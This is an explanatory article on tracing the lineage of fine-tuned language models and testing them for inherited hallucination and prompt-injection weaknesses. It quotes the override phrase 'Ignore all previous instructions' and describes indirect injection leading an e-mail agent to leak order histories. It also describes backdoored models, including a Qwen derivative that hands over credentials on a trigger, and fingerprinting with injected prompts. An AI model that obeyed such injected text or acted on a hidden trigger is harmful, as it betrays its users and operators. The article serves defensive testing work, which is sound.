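# Monitoring hallucination and prompt-injection risks across fine-tuned language models

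## Base models, their derivatives and the two risks

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next *token* (a word or a piece of one). Its predictions depend on its *weights*, billions of numbers adjusted during training. Training such a model from scratch is expensive, so most organisations alter one that someone else has published. The published model from which a family of altered models descends is the *base model*, whether or not its maker has already trained it to follow instructions. A *derivative* is a model made from another model. Its *parent model* is the one its maker started from directly, which may itself be a derivative. Its *lineage* is the chain of parents back to the base model.

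Two weaknesses of language models matter to anyone who builds on them. *Hallucination* is a fluent statement that is false or that the text supplied to the model does not support. *Prompt injection* is text in a model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instruction instead of its user's or operator's. A derivative can keep its parent's weaknesses of both kinds, lose some and acquire others. A first clue to what to expect is how much of the parent remains in the derivative's weights, which depends on how the derivative was made.

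### How a derivative is made

*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specific set of examples. *Full fine-tuning* can change every weight, though many barely change. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after each stage of training, and counted a weight as unchanged if the difference was no more than 0.00001. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce example answers, left only 6–15% of the weights unchanged. Reinforcement learning, which rewards some of the model's outputs over others, left 68.5–96% unchanged.

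Those shares depend on how large a difference counts as a change. *What Broke & Why* (2026) used a looser tolerance for its own reinforcement-learning runs and found that no weight had moved by even 1% of the standard deviation of the base model's weights. It describes the update as tiny shifts spread over the whole model, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues see a distinct subset of changed weights. In both accounts the weights stay close to the base model's, but the behaviour may not. For example, 86% of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's weights match those of its pretrained base model, and changes to the rest were enough to make the model reason at length before answering.

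Another method, which takes fewer computing resources, freezes the parent's weights and trains a small add-on called an *adapter*. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the most common kind, low-rank adaptation. For a weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns, LoRA trains two thin matrices, B (d × r) and A (r × k), where r is very small, and the model then computes with W₀ + BA. B starts at zero, so the derivative is initially identical to its parent. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and r = 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of nearly 17 million. The maker can ship the adapter as a separate file or add BA to W₀, and anyone who has the adapter can subtract it again.

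Merging a LoRA adapter into its base model changes nearly every entry of the matrices it covers and leaves the other matrices unchanged. In *What Broke & Why*, the unchanged matrices included the layers that turn tokens into numbers and back, and the total change was about a seventh of that from full fine-tuning. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) cites an experiment in which, after instruction training, LoRA models stayed closer to the pretrained model's knowledge, while fully fine-tuned models fitted the new examples more closely. A LoRA derivative might therefore keep more of its parent's faults as well as more of its knowledge, but only testing for those faults can show whether it does.

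*Merging* combines several fine-tuned models into one without further training. In the simplest form, which *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) sets out under the name task arithmetic, one subtracts the base model's weights from those of each fine-tuned model and adds the differences, suitably scaled, back to the base model. The base model's weights thus remain as the common term, and the result has several parents. A shared starting point is what makes this work, according to Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*. Fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model stay near enough to each other that a point between them still performs well. Networks trained separately from scratch arrange their internal units in unrelated orders, and a plain average of their weights usually performs badly. (People also say "merging"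 for folding a LoRA adapter into its own parent, which involves only one fine-tuned model.)

*Quantisation* stores each weight with fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16, which shrinks a model of 8 billion weights from about 16 gigabytes to a little over 4. The model's layout stays the same, but hardly any weight keeps its exact value, because the software rounds each one to the nearest of the few levels available. This rounding can change weights much more than the earlier fine-tuning did. Suppose sixteen evenly spaced levels span three standard deviations on either side of zero, so that neighbouring levels are 0.4 standard deviations apart. In *What Broke & Why*, fine-tuning moved no weight by as much as one-fortieth of that gap. Most weights would round to the same level before and after such fine-tuning, so testing the unquantised model does little to guarantee how the quantised one will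 behave.

In *distillation*, one model (the student) learns from the outputs of another (the teacher), either its text or the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token. The student can learn whatever behaviour the training examples show without copying any of the teacher's weights, and the two models can differ in size and architecture. A student that started as a published model therefore derives from both that model and the teacher, but comparing weights will reveal only its link to the published model.

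### Hallucination

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the first author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. They call this an *extrinsic* hallucination, a false statement about the world. An *intrinsic* hallucination contradicts the prompt. For example, when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, the same model answered 2 or 3 in ten trials.

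For work with documents, the second kind of hallucination has to be defined more broadly, to include anything the supplied text does not support. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) uses such a definition. A model needs a separate test for each kind because either can easily occur without the other. A contract summary that adds a notice period is unsupported even if the period happens to be right, while a faithful summary of a mistaken report is well supported but false.

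Training produces hallucinations even if every sentence in the training text is true. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next token of a vast body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that if a model's probabilities fit that text well, its error rate when generating text must be at least roughly twice its error rate when judging whether statements are valid. Models make few errors in grammar and spelling because these follow patterns, but birthdays are arbitrary. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text occur exactly once, the pretrained model should be expected to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to answer "I don't know", but most benchmarks give no credit for that, while a guess sometimes earns a point. The peer-reviewed successor, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026),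 gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and had an error rate above three-quarters, yet its accuracy was slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained. A model can avoid hallucinating by abstaining whenever it is unsure, so the proof does not show that hallucination is inevitable.

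A derivative inherits its base model's weights, so it starts with the same gaps in knowledge left by pretraining. Much of a model's readiness to guess comes from later training, and further training can strengthen or weaken it. Some errors have another source. Hu, Tong and colleagues described a scientist in terms that fitted two people, added one fact that ruled out one of them, and asked models which person was meant. Hallucination rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight model configurations, and many errors persisted even when the model correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts. Fine-tuning that only supplies more facts would do little to prevent such errors.

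### Prompt injection

An application built on a language model joins several texts into one input: the operator's standing instructions (the *system prompt*), the user's request, and any documents or messages that the task needs. In *direct* prompt injection, the attacker types an instruction into the chat. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence prompt injection* gives the example of a message that opens with "Ignore all previous instructions" and then asks for the application's hidden rules. In *indirect* prompt injection, the attacker puts the instruction in data, such as a web page that an innocent user asks the model to summarise, and the user may never see the instruction.

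Databases had a similar problem, SQL injection, in which an attacker slips a command into a field meant for data. Programmers can prevent it by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), points out that a language model has no such boundary between commands and data. It receives one sequence of tokens and predicts the next token. The NCSC therefore thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully solve the problem.

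Developers put markers between the system prompt, the user's words and other material, but those markers are tokens too, and they work only as well as the model has learned to use them. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* similarly explains that because everything arrives as plain text, the model has to rely on its past training and on the prompts themselves. The tendency to read an e-mail without following instructions in it therefore lies in the weights. A derivative can inherit that tendency, however strong or weak it was in the parent, and fine-tuning can disrupt it.

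A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its maker trained it to refuse, such as directions for building a weapon. The attacker is the user, who is trying to get around the maker's rules. An injected instruction, by contrast, may be harmless in itself. An e-mail assistant should forward a message to a given address when its user asks, so training it to refuse dangerous requests does not ensure that it will ignore a stranger who asks for the same forwarding. A good score on jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence that a model resists injection. Studies often mix the two, partly because both can come through the chat box.

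A *backdoor*, unlike an inherited weakness, is planted deliberately. It is a hidden behaviour that someone trains or edits into a model, and it appears only when a certain trigger is present. OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, guidance from a non-profit body for software security, describes an attacker who fine-tunes a popular open model to do well on safety benchmarks while still responding to narrow triggers, and another who supplies a malicious LoRA adapter for others to merge. Its remedies include trusted suppliers, digital signatures and file hashes (short codes that reveal whether a file has changed). These would not catch an inherited weakness, because everyone in the lineage may have acted honestly and every file may be exactly what its maker published.

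### A running case

A hypothetical firm sells household appliances. It downloads an open instruction-following model with 8 billion weights as its base model and trains a LoRA adapter on several years of support tickets. It merges the adapter into the weights, quantises the model to 4 bits so that it runs on cheaper hardware, and connects it to the support mailbox, where the model reads customers' messages, looks up orders and sends replies.

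The base model is the parent of the fine-tuned model, which is the parent of the quantised one. Behaviour can change when the firm trains the adapter and again when it rounds the weights. Merging the adapter into the base weights should change almost nothing, because the model effectively uses the sum W₀ + BA either way. Connecting the model to e-mail changes no weights but may be the most consequential step, because an injected instruction that could previously have spoiled an answer on a screen can now make the model send a customer's order history to a stranger.

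To find out which failures came from the base model, the firm runs the same test items on the parent and the derivative. An item that both fail is an *inherited failure*, and one that only the derivative fails is a *new failure*. The *carry-over rate* is the share of the parent's failures that the derivative repeats. Suppose the base model fails 40 of 200 questions about appliance manuals, and the fine-tuned model fails 42, including 30 of the original 40. The adapter has fixed ten failures and introduced twelve, although the total rose by only two, and the carry-over rate is 75%.

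A shared failure does not prove that two models are related by descent, because unrelated models can also fail on a hard question. Coming from the same company does not prove it either. Two such models may share much of their training text, but if the company trained each from scratch, neither inherited anything from the other's weights. Researchers have studied separately trained models like these more often than true pairs of parent and derivative, and the published results on them are less relevant to the firm's own case.

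The firm has good reason to monitor hallucination and prompt injection together. Its model inherited both risks from the models it was derived from, and a new adapter, another quantisation or a newer base model can change both. One round of comparisons after each such change can therefore cover the two. A remedy for one risk might also worsen the other. For example, training the model to stick closely to supplied text could reduce unsupported statements but make the model more likely to follow instructions in that text. This is a conjecture, but it is easy to test if both sets of test items are available.

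The two risks need different treatment in daily use. Hallucination arises under benign inputs, as Hu, Tong and colleagues note, so ordinary support mail will trigger it, and the firm can estimate how often by checking a random sample of replies. Injection requires an attacker. A month with no detected injections may mean only that nobody tried, and an attacker who fails can reword the message and send it again. The firm has to run its own attacks to learn its *attack success rate*, the share of attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's goal, and the figure will hold only for the kinds of attack it tries.

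## Finding out which model a derivative was made from

To count inherited failures, a tester needs to run the same test items on the parent model. The appliance firm knows its model's parent because it did the fine-tuning itself. If it had instead bought a finished support model from a supplier who would say only that the model was "our own", the supplier would probably have adapted a published model, since that costs much less than training from scratch. The firm could start with what the supplier or the model's web page declares about the parent. If the declaration is missing or doubtful, the firm could compare the model's answers with those of likely parents, or compare the weights if it has the files.

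### What makers declare

Hugging Face, the largest public collection of machine-learning models, gives each model a page with *metadata*, a block of structured labels. Most pages also have a *model card*, a document about the model's uses, performance and risks. The most important label for tracing lineage is base_model, which identifies the model's immediate parent. That parent may itself be derived from another model. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) gives the example of Llama-3.1-SuperNova-Lite, whose metadata lists Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as its base model, along with a Llama 3 licence and a training dataset. A program can trace a longer lineage by looking up the parent's metadata, then the grandparent's, until it reaches a model with no base_model label.

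*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses these labels to map the families among 1.86 million models. The families vary widely in size and shape. The one descended from IBM's Granite 3.1 has 147 members over five generations. IBM's model has eighteen direct children, thirteen quantised copies and five fine-tunes, and only two of the fine-tunes have children of their own. A merged model has several parents, so tracing it or its descendants backwards can lead to more than one base model. The map covers fine-tunes, adapters, quantisations and merges but has no separate category for distillation, so a teacher that contributed only its outputs could easily go unrecorded.

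A company that runs many models can keep the same information in an *AI bill of materials*, a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software in a system. Both main formats can record lineage. In CycloneDX, a component's "pedigree" can list its ancestors, and SPDX 3.0 records relationships between components, including "descendant of" and "trained on". But a bill of materials is only as complete as the information people put into it. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) describes a program that generates these bills from Hugging Face metadata and leaves the gaps unfilled so that they can be measured. A bill generated from the support model's page may look more official than the page, but it will not list a parent if the supplier never named one there.

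### How declarations fail

*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) surveyed 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face and found that only 29.6% had a base_model label naming their parent model. An earlier analysis of 63,000 models by Horwitz and colleagues, cited in *Cataloguing Hugging Face Models to Software Engineering Activities* (2025), found nearly the same share, 30.2%. Some of the unlabeled models were trained from scratch and had no parent to declare, so the surveys don't show how often makers left out a parent that exists. The counts also give abandoned experiments the same weight as popular models, and fewer than 8% of the 1.9 million models had received even one "like".

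Even if few makers of derivatives fail to name the parent model, the omissions add up along a chain. If nine in ten named it, independently of each other, a model four links away from its base model would have a complete declared lineage only about 66% of the time.

A label can also be wrong. *Cataloguing Hugging Face Models to Software Engineering Activities* notes that information about models is often incomplete or inaccurate because their makers supply it. A supplier might name the wrong parent on purpose, or name none, to escape the terms of the real parent's licence.

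Licence information can also be lost between a parent model and its derivatives. In a sample of 6,664 models, *Permissive-Washing* found no licence file for 93.4%, although only 18.4% lacked a README, the file that holds the model card. A maker can name a licence in the metadata without including its text, but *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) notes that these labels are also self-reported. A label such as "other" does not identify a particular licence. Laufer and colleagues found that licences tend to change from restrictive or commercial to permissive down a lineage, sometimes contrary to the parent's terms. These changes create legal trouble and make tracing harder, because a Llama 3 licence suggests which family a derivative belongs to, while the widely used Apache 2.0 licence does not.

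About 67% of the models in Laufer and colleagues' data had a model card, and the cards became shorter and relied more on templates further down the families. A warning on the base model's card may therefore be missing from its descendants' cards. When a model's page doesn't declare a parent, looking for the most similar page is an unreliable way to find it. Two models fine-tuned from the same parent had, on average, more similar metadata than a parent and its child, because makers tend to change the labels in the same directions, for example towards English only. Someone who matched the support model to the most similar page would be quite likely to find a sibling instead of the parent.

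### Comparing answers

The firm may be able to reach the supplier's model only through an *API*, an interface that accepts prompts and returns answers. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, devised a test for this situation. It relies on a derivative usually choosing many of the same next words as its parent, even on text unrelated to its fine-tuning. But any two competent models of English will often choose the same next word, so the test checks whether the supplier's model agrees with a candidate parent more than with unrelated models.

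The tester first draws a set of T short random prompts and avoids any with an obvious continuation. "To be or not to" would be useless, because nearly every model continues it with "be". Every model receives the same prompts, and the tester keeps only the first token of each answer. (If the API adds randomness to the choice of tokens, the tester can repeat a prompt and take the most frequent one.) The similarity between the suspect *g* and the candidate parent *f* is the share of prompts on which their tokens match:

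μ = (number of prompts *x* for which *f*(*x*) = *g*(*x*)) / T

Next, the tester calculates the same share for the suspect and each of several *control models*, which should resemble the candidate in purpose and ability but must not be ancestors of the suspect. For the candidate Llama-3.2-1B, Nikolić and colleagues suggest Llama-3.2-3B, GPT2-large and Qwen2-1.5B. A control from the candidate's maker is useful because the candidate then has to match the suspect better than a model that may share much of the candidate's training text. Without such a control, the tester could mistake a similarity between models from the same maker for evidence that the suspect was made from the candidate.

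For each control, a z-test (a standard test for comparing two proportions) gives a p-value, the probability of seeing the candidate ahead by at least the observed margin if it were no more similar to the suspect than that control is. A single test with a threshold of 0.05 has a 5% risk of a false result, but the risk of at least one false result grows with the number of controls. To keep the total risk at 5%, Nikolić and colleagues use the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and compares the *k*th with 0.05/(*m* − *k* + 1). With ten controls, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.005, the next at most about 0.0056, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. The candidate counts as an ancestor only if every comparison passes.

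Suppose the firm sends 1,000 prompts to the support model, a candidate parent and ten controls. The candidate matches the support model on 50% of the prompts, and the closest control on 44%. The p-value for that control is about 0.004, and the other nine are no larger, so all ten comparisons pass. If the closest control had matched on 47%, its p-value would be about 0.09 and the test would fail. With 3,000 prompts and the same 50% and 47% match rates, the p-value would drop to about 0.01. If the other controls were well behind, the firm would then conclude from a lead of three percentage points that the candidate was an ancestor.

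Often there is no single obvious candidate, so the tester can compare the suspect with a set of possible parents and the controls at once. The test identifies a candidate as the parent only if it is significantly more similar to the suspect than every other model in the comparison, including the other candidates. If the most similar model is a control, the test finds no parent.

Nikolić and colleagues tried this version on two collections of popular models from Hugging Face. One had 100 derivatives of 10 pretrained models with 1 to 4 billion weights, and the other 383 derivatives of 57 pretrained models with fewer than 1 billion. With 3,000 prompts per model, precision (the share of the test's positive verdicts that were right) was 90–95%, and recall (the share of true derivatives that the test found) was 80–90%. When the tester already had a particular parent in mind, precision was close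 to 100%.

On the smaller models, going from 500 to 2,000 prompts raised recall from 56% to 77% but lowered precision from 95% to 92%. A larger sample makes the test sensitive to slighter similarities, some of which come from shared training data or a shared purpose rather than descent. The 5% threshold limits the risk of seeing a difference in similarity where none exists, but not the risk that a real difference has some other cause. The true parent was also not the most similar model in 7% of cases in one collection and 11% in the other, and more prompts would not fix those cases.

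The choice of controls had a much greater effect. With only four controls picked at random, precision fell to 55% on the larger models and below 10% on the smaller ones, a more varied group that included medical and coding models. If none of the controls writes code, any candidate that does will look suspiciously close to a coding model. The firm should therefore include controls that are good at customer-service English. It should also leave out any that descend from the candidate, since these would raise the threshold the candidate has to exceed and could cause the test to miss a true parent.

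A tester who pays for each query can reduce the number needed. One method draws 64 possible prompts at a time and keeps the one on which the known models disagree most. This cut the number of prompts needed from 3,000 to 500 without reducing accuracy. Dropping unpromising candidates and controls early worked less well. On the larger models, it reduced the average number of queries per model from 1,000 to 605, but recall fell from 86% to 63%.

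These results may not hold for the firm's model, which has 8 billion weights, twice as many as the largest that Nikolić and colleagues tested. Their experiments also assumed that the maker of a derivative was not trying to evade the test. A supplier who was trying to could add noise to the outputs or train the model much further, although enough extra training would cost nearly as much as starting from scratch. The experiments looked for a derivative's origin among pretrained models, so the published accuracy is for finding the root of a family. Choosing between the base model and a fine-tuned version of it would probably be harder, since both would resemble the suspect and one would have to be significantly closer to be chosen. A wrong choice could distort a count of inherited failures, because the firm might blame the base model for a fault that an intermediate maker had introduced.

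### Comparing weights

If the firm has the model's files, it can look in them for the parent's weights. This is easiest when the derivative has a merged LoRA adapter, because merging leaves some matrices unchanged. Two models trained separately would not have millions of identical numbers, so an exact match in a large matrix is close to proof that both contain a copy of the same original.

Full fine-tuning can change nearly every weight, but usually by very little, so the firm can check whether one model was made from another by calculating the correlation between their corresponding weights. The correlation should be near 1 for a model and its fine-tuned derivative. It should be near zero for two models trained separately because, as Song and Zheng explain, such networks arrange their internal units in unrelated orders. The calculation has to subtract the average of each set of weights first,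 because some weights in a language model are scaling factors that may all lie close to 1 and would otherwise make any two models look alike.

Quantisation removes most exact matches between the original weights and the derivative's, but the two sets remain highly correlated. In the earlier example of sixteen levels spaced 0.4 standard deviations apart, rounding moves a typical weight by about 0.1 standard deviations, and the correlation between the original and rounded weights is still about 0.99. Quantisation may change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways, but it does little to hide which model the derivative was made from.

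Direct comparison has some simple weaknesses. A supplier can reorder a network's internal units and rearrange the connections between them to match. The model still gives the same answers, but the tester has to work out which units correspond before a comparison will find any correlation. Removing layers or changing their size causes similar trouble. In a merged model, each parent's contribution may be diluted, so the tester has to check several candidates.

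Correlation is also symmetrical, so it can show that two models are related, but not which came first or whether both descend from a third. Publication dates help, although Hugging Face has accurate ones only for models uploaded after 2 March 2022. Laufer and colleagues mention work by Sclocchi and colleagues in which models with larger weights tended to be nearer the top of the family tree. This tendency might help to decide between two candidates but could not settle a dispute.

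Distillation is the main case that comparing weights can miss, because a student model may share no weights with its teacher and still have learned its mistakes. Comparing answers might show that the student resembles its teacher, but it could not distinguish distillation from fine-tuning, and the resemblance might be limited to the subjects that the training examples covered. The firm would be wise to use both methods when it can. If the answers matched strongly but the weights did not match at all, that would suggest distillation, deliberate disguise or very similar training data.

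### Fingerprints from injected prompts

Random prompts are inefficient for telling models apart because most of them elicit nothing distinctive. A tester who has the candidate base model's weights can use prompt injection to design better ones. The tester takes an ordinary request and inserts an instruction to choose one arbitrary word over another. A search program then alters the inserted text, often until it looks like gibberish, and keeps the versions that reliably make the base model choose the desired word. A collection of these prompts serves as a fingerprint of the base model because the prompts depend on quirks in how that model responds to instructions in its input.

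The tester then sends the same prompts to the suspect model. Suppose there are 100 prompts, and unrelated models make the desired choice on about half of them. If the prompts are independent, a suspect that makes the desired choice on 85 would be seven standard deviations above the 50 expected by chance. As with random prompts, the tester has to measure the chance rate on control models rather than assume it.

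Unlike a *watermark*, a fingerprint of this kind needs no preparation by the maker of the base model. Watermarking requires the maker to alter the training so that the model and its descendants carry a recognisable signal, which is impossible for models already public. Nikolić and colleagues add that altering the training may make the model worse and ordinary customisation can weaken the signal.

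The search needs the base model's weights or a great many queries to it, although the suspect model only has to answer prompts. A failure to find the fingerprint is also harder to interpret than a success, because the suspect could still be derived from the base model. Its supplier might have erased the fingerprint by training the model to resist injection, or a filter in front of the API might have removed the injected text before it reached the model. If the fingerprint is found, the suspect has kept some of the base model's response to injected text, though not necessarily a weakness that an attacker could exploit.

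### Signatures and the order of checks

A *cryptographic signature* instead shows whether a file is exactly the one that a particular publisher released. The publisher computes a hash of the model's files and signs it with a secret key. Anyone who downloads the files can compute the hash again and check it against the signature with the publisher's public key. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so the check fails. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, presents signing as a foundation for trust between the makers and users of models because it lets users verify a model's origin and authenticity (CoSAI, 2025).

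Microsoft and NVIDIA put such checks first in joint guidance on *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download. Scovetta (2026) announced the guidance on Microsoft's security blog that October, in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, the guidance advises companies to "establish provenance before behavior", and to use signatures to confirm that they received the file originally published. If a model has no signature, the company should record its integrity as an open risk. The guidance also warns that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its built-in protections without reducing its performance on tasks. A firm that judged its support model only by how well it answered customers would not notice that the protections had weakened.

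According to the guidance, the reason for this order is that behavioural testing, however extensive, can establish only how a model behaves, not what it is. This argument is persuasive for tampering. Help Net Security describes an experiment in which the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using a public dataset and a rented graphics processor. When the altered model encountered its trigger while running inside a coding tool, it handed over the project's credentials. Random test prompts would almost certainly miss the trigger. Checking the files before testing the model is also safer because model files often come in a format called Pickle, which can run hidden code when opened. A malicious file could therefore do damage before the first test question.

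The guidance is too strong as a claim about lineage. Nikolić and colleagues show that behaviour can be good, if fallible, evidence of which model a derivative came from. Their kind of test and a signature check fail in different ways. The backdoored Qwen model is a derivative of Qwen, so an ancestry test should identify it as one without revealing the tampering. In another experiment that Help Net Security describes, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a backdoor by altering about 0.02% of a model's weights, which would hardly affect a correlation. If Alibaba had signed the original Qwen files and the buyer checked the signature, the check would expose either kind of alteration to Alibaba's own models.

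A signature authenticates a file but doesn't show that the signer's claims about it are true. The supplier could sign the support model with its backdoor in place, and the signature would be valid. A parent model's signature also doesn't carry over to its derivatives. When the appliance firm merges its adapter or rounds the weights to 4 bits, it creates a new file with a new hash, which no longer matches the base model's signature. Signing therefore establishes a lineage only if the maker at each step signs an honest record of which files went in and which came out.

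Tools for tracing a model's lineage may become easier to obtain. In December 2026 NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, a free set of tools. It builds on risk categories that NVIDIA had developed with Microsoft, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026). A Chinese news report, IT之家's *助力 AI 管控*, lists tracing a model's origin among the areas that Cisco's contributions cover.

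The firm can avoid these tests for models it makes itself by keeping records as it goes. It should check the base model's signature, if there is one, and save hashes of the files it downloaded, because a maker can later replace the files behind the same name. It should also record the adapter, the version of the support tickets used to train it, and the quantisation settings. If the firm keeps the merged model from before quantisation, it can later find out whether a new failure came from the adapter or from quantisation. It can also use the hashes to tell immediately whether a warning about a particular version of the base model applies to its own.

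## Which hallucinations a derivative inherits and which fine-tuning adds

Once the appliance firm knows its model's parent, it knows where inherited faults would come from, but not how many to expect. The number may differ between the model's ability to use text in the prompt, which a support model needs when it answers from a manual, and its ability to recall facts that pretraining stored in the weights. Fine-tuning seems to leave much of the mechanism for using the prompt in place, but it can damage recall if the training examples contain facts that the model doesn't know.

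### Attention heads that track the supplied text

Each layer of a language model contains multiple *attention heads*. A head gives every earlier token a weight and passes on a mixture of the information at those positions. Vicuna-7B, a chat model made from Llama 2, has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the heads that carry information about the supplied text in a model like Vicuna do the same in its derivatives.

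To score the heads, they gave a model thousands of examples, each with a passage, a question and an answer. Half of the answers agreed with the passage. In one of the others, the passage places a mountain in the Lake District National Park and the answer puts it in the Yorkshire Dales. The model only had to process these examples, not write anything. At the last token of the answer, the researchers recorded each head's output, a list of numbers *x*, and trained a simple classifier, called a *linear probe*, to tell from that list whether the answer was truthful:

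p(truthful) = σ(θ · *x*)

Here θ is a list of learned weights, one for each number in *x*, and σ converts the weighted sum into a probability. The researchers trained the probe on four-fifths of the examples and tested it on the remaining fifth. They did this five times, holding back a different fifth each time, and called the average accuracy the head's *truth score*. A head that scores 0.5 carries no usable signal, since half of the answers are truthful. A score of 0.8 means the probe classified four in five answers correctly from that head alone.

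Choi and colleagues then compared the scores of corresponding heads in parent models and their derivatives. They paired Vicuna-7B with LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT, which can also process images, and Qwen2.5-7B with two similar derivatives. The correlations ranged from about 0.77 to 0.98. When they scored Vicuna-7B with text data and its derivatives with image data, the correlations were still 0.51–0.64. The correlations between Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, which another company trained separately, were only 0.04–0.08.

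The likely reason is that fine-tuning barely changed the weights of the attention heads. They differed by about 0.03 on average between Vicuna and its derivatives, compared with 1.01 between Vicuna and Mistral. Choi and colleagues add that fine-tuning changed the early layers most, while 80% of LLaVA-1.5's twenty highest-scoring heads are in layers 10 to 31. This argument is weak because those are 22 of the 32 layers, so about fourteen of twenty randomly chosen heads would be in them, not many fewer than the sixteen observed.

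The near-zero correlation with Mistral is also less striking than it looks, because separately trained models order their internal units differently. The seventh head in one model has no particular counterpart in another, and the numbers in the heads' outputs have no common meaning across such models. When the researchers rotated Vicuna's probes to line up with Mistral's and applied them to Mistral, the correlation with Mistral's own truth scores rose from 0.10 to 0.31, although fitting the rotation may itself have produced some of the rise. Unrelated models might therefore have similar abilities in different places. Models in the same family share an arrangement of heads, but this doesn't show that they hallucinate more alike than unrelated models do.

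Some evidence suggests that the inherited heads affect what a derivative writes. Choi and colleagues strengthened the heads in the derivative that had high truth scores in the parent. In LLaVA-1.5's descriptions of images, the share of sentences that mentioned an absent object fell from 23.0% to 17.4%. Using the derivative's own scores reduced it only to 21.6%. Strengthening and weakening heads at random made LLaVA-1.5 worse on a related test. The results for one Qwen derivative were mixed. Slightly fewer of its sentences mentioned an absent object, but a larger share of the objects it mentioned were absent.

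The method barely improved answers that rely on stored knowledge. On TruthfulQA, whose questions come without a passage, using the parent's scores raised the truthfulness of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 56.4% to 56.9%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. The heads therefore matter mainly for unsupported statements about a text, such as when a support model misreads a manual.

A truth score also measures what a probe can extract from a head, and the rest of the model may not use that information. A parent and its derivative can behave quite differently on the same test. On HaluEval, which asks a model to distinguish factual answers from hallucinated ones, Qwen2.5-7B flagged 42% of the cases it should have flagged (its recall), while its instruction-tuned derivative flagged under 13%. Both models scored well below the 50% accuracy expected from guessing, so the test may have measured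 how they handled the task's format as much as their judgement. Choi and colleagues did not count the wrong answers that a parent and its derivative shared.

### The same failures before and after fine-tuning

Tang, Chatterjee and Garg (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*, made such a count for a translation model. The parent was ALMA-7B-R, itself a derivative of Llama 2. They trained a LoRA adapter on pairs of translations of the same sentence, one hallucinated by ALMA and one better, so that the derivative would favour the better kind. Parent and derivative then translated the same 473,000 English news sentences into five languages.

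An automatic detector scored how much the meaning of each translation differed from that of its source, and the researchers counted a score of 0.5 or more as a hallucination. Native speakers checked samples of the flagged translations and found severe errors in 97% of the Chinese ones and 87% of the German ones.

| Translation from English into | Parent's hallucinations | Derivative's hallucinations | Sentences on which both hallucinated | Identical hallucinations |
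|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 2,192 | 80 | 34 | 3 |
| Icelandic | 388 | 35 | 10 | 4 |
| Russian | 196 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Czech | 179 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| German | 39 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The paper's text gives 30 shared sentences for Chinese, but its table gives 34, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. With the table's figure, the carry-over rate is 34 out of 2,192, or about 1.6%. Those 34 sentences make up 42.5% of the derivative's hallucinations, and the other 46 are new. Judged by the first percentage alone, inheritance looks negligible, but the second makes it look like a major cause of the remaining hallucinations.

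If the two models had failed independently, the expected number of sentences on which both failed would have been about 0.4. The derivative was well over a hundred times as likely to fail on a sentence where the parent had hallucinated as on one the parent had translated properly. Although fine-tuning removed nearly all the parent's failures, those failures still predicted very well where the derivative would fail.

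Some of this must be due to the sentences themselves. When ALMA translated another set of the same size, 202 sentences produced hallucinations in Czech and 2,178 in Chinese. Seventeen did so in both languages, compared with about one expected by chance. Quotation marks, web addresses or words in capitals made hallucinations more likely in some of the languages, and sentences containing them might cause any model to hallucinate, related or not. Tang and colleagues also ran a separately trained translation model, NLLB-3.3B, on the same sentences, and it hallucinated 38,302 times in Chinese. But they compared only the totals, so we don't know how many of the 34 sentences also made NLLB hallucinate, and can't tell how many of those failures come from the weights that ALMA passed on.

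The derivative's wording exactly matched its parent's in only three of the 34 Chinese failures they shared. A filter that searched the derivative's output for exact copies of the parent's errors would therefore have caught only three of its 80 Chinese hallucinations.

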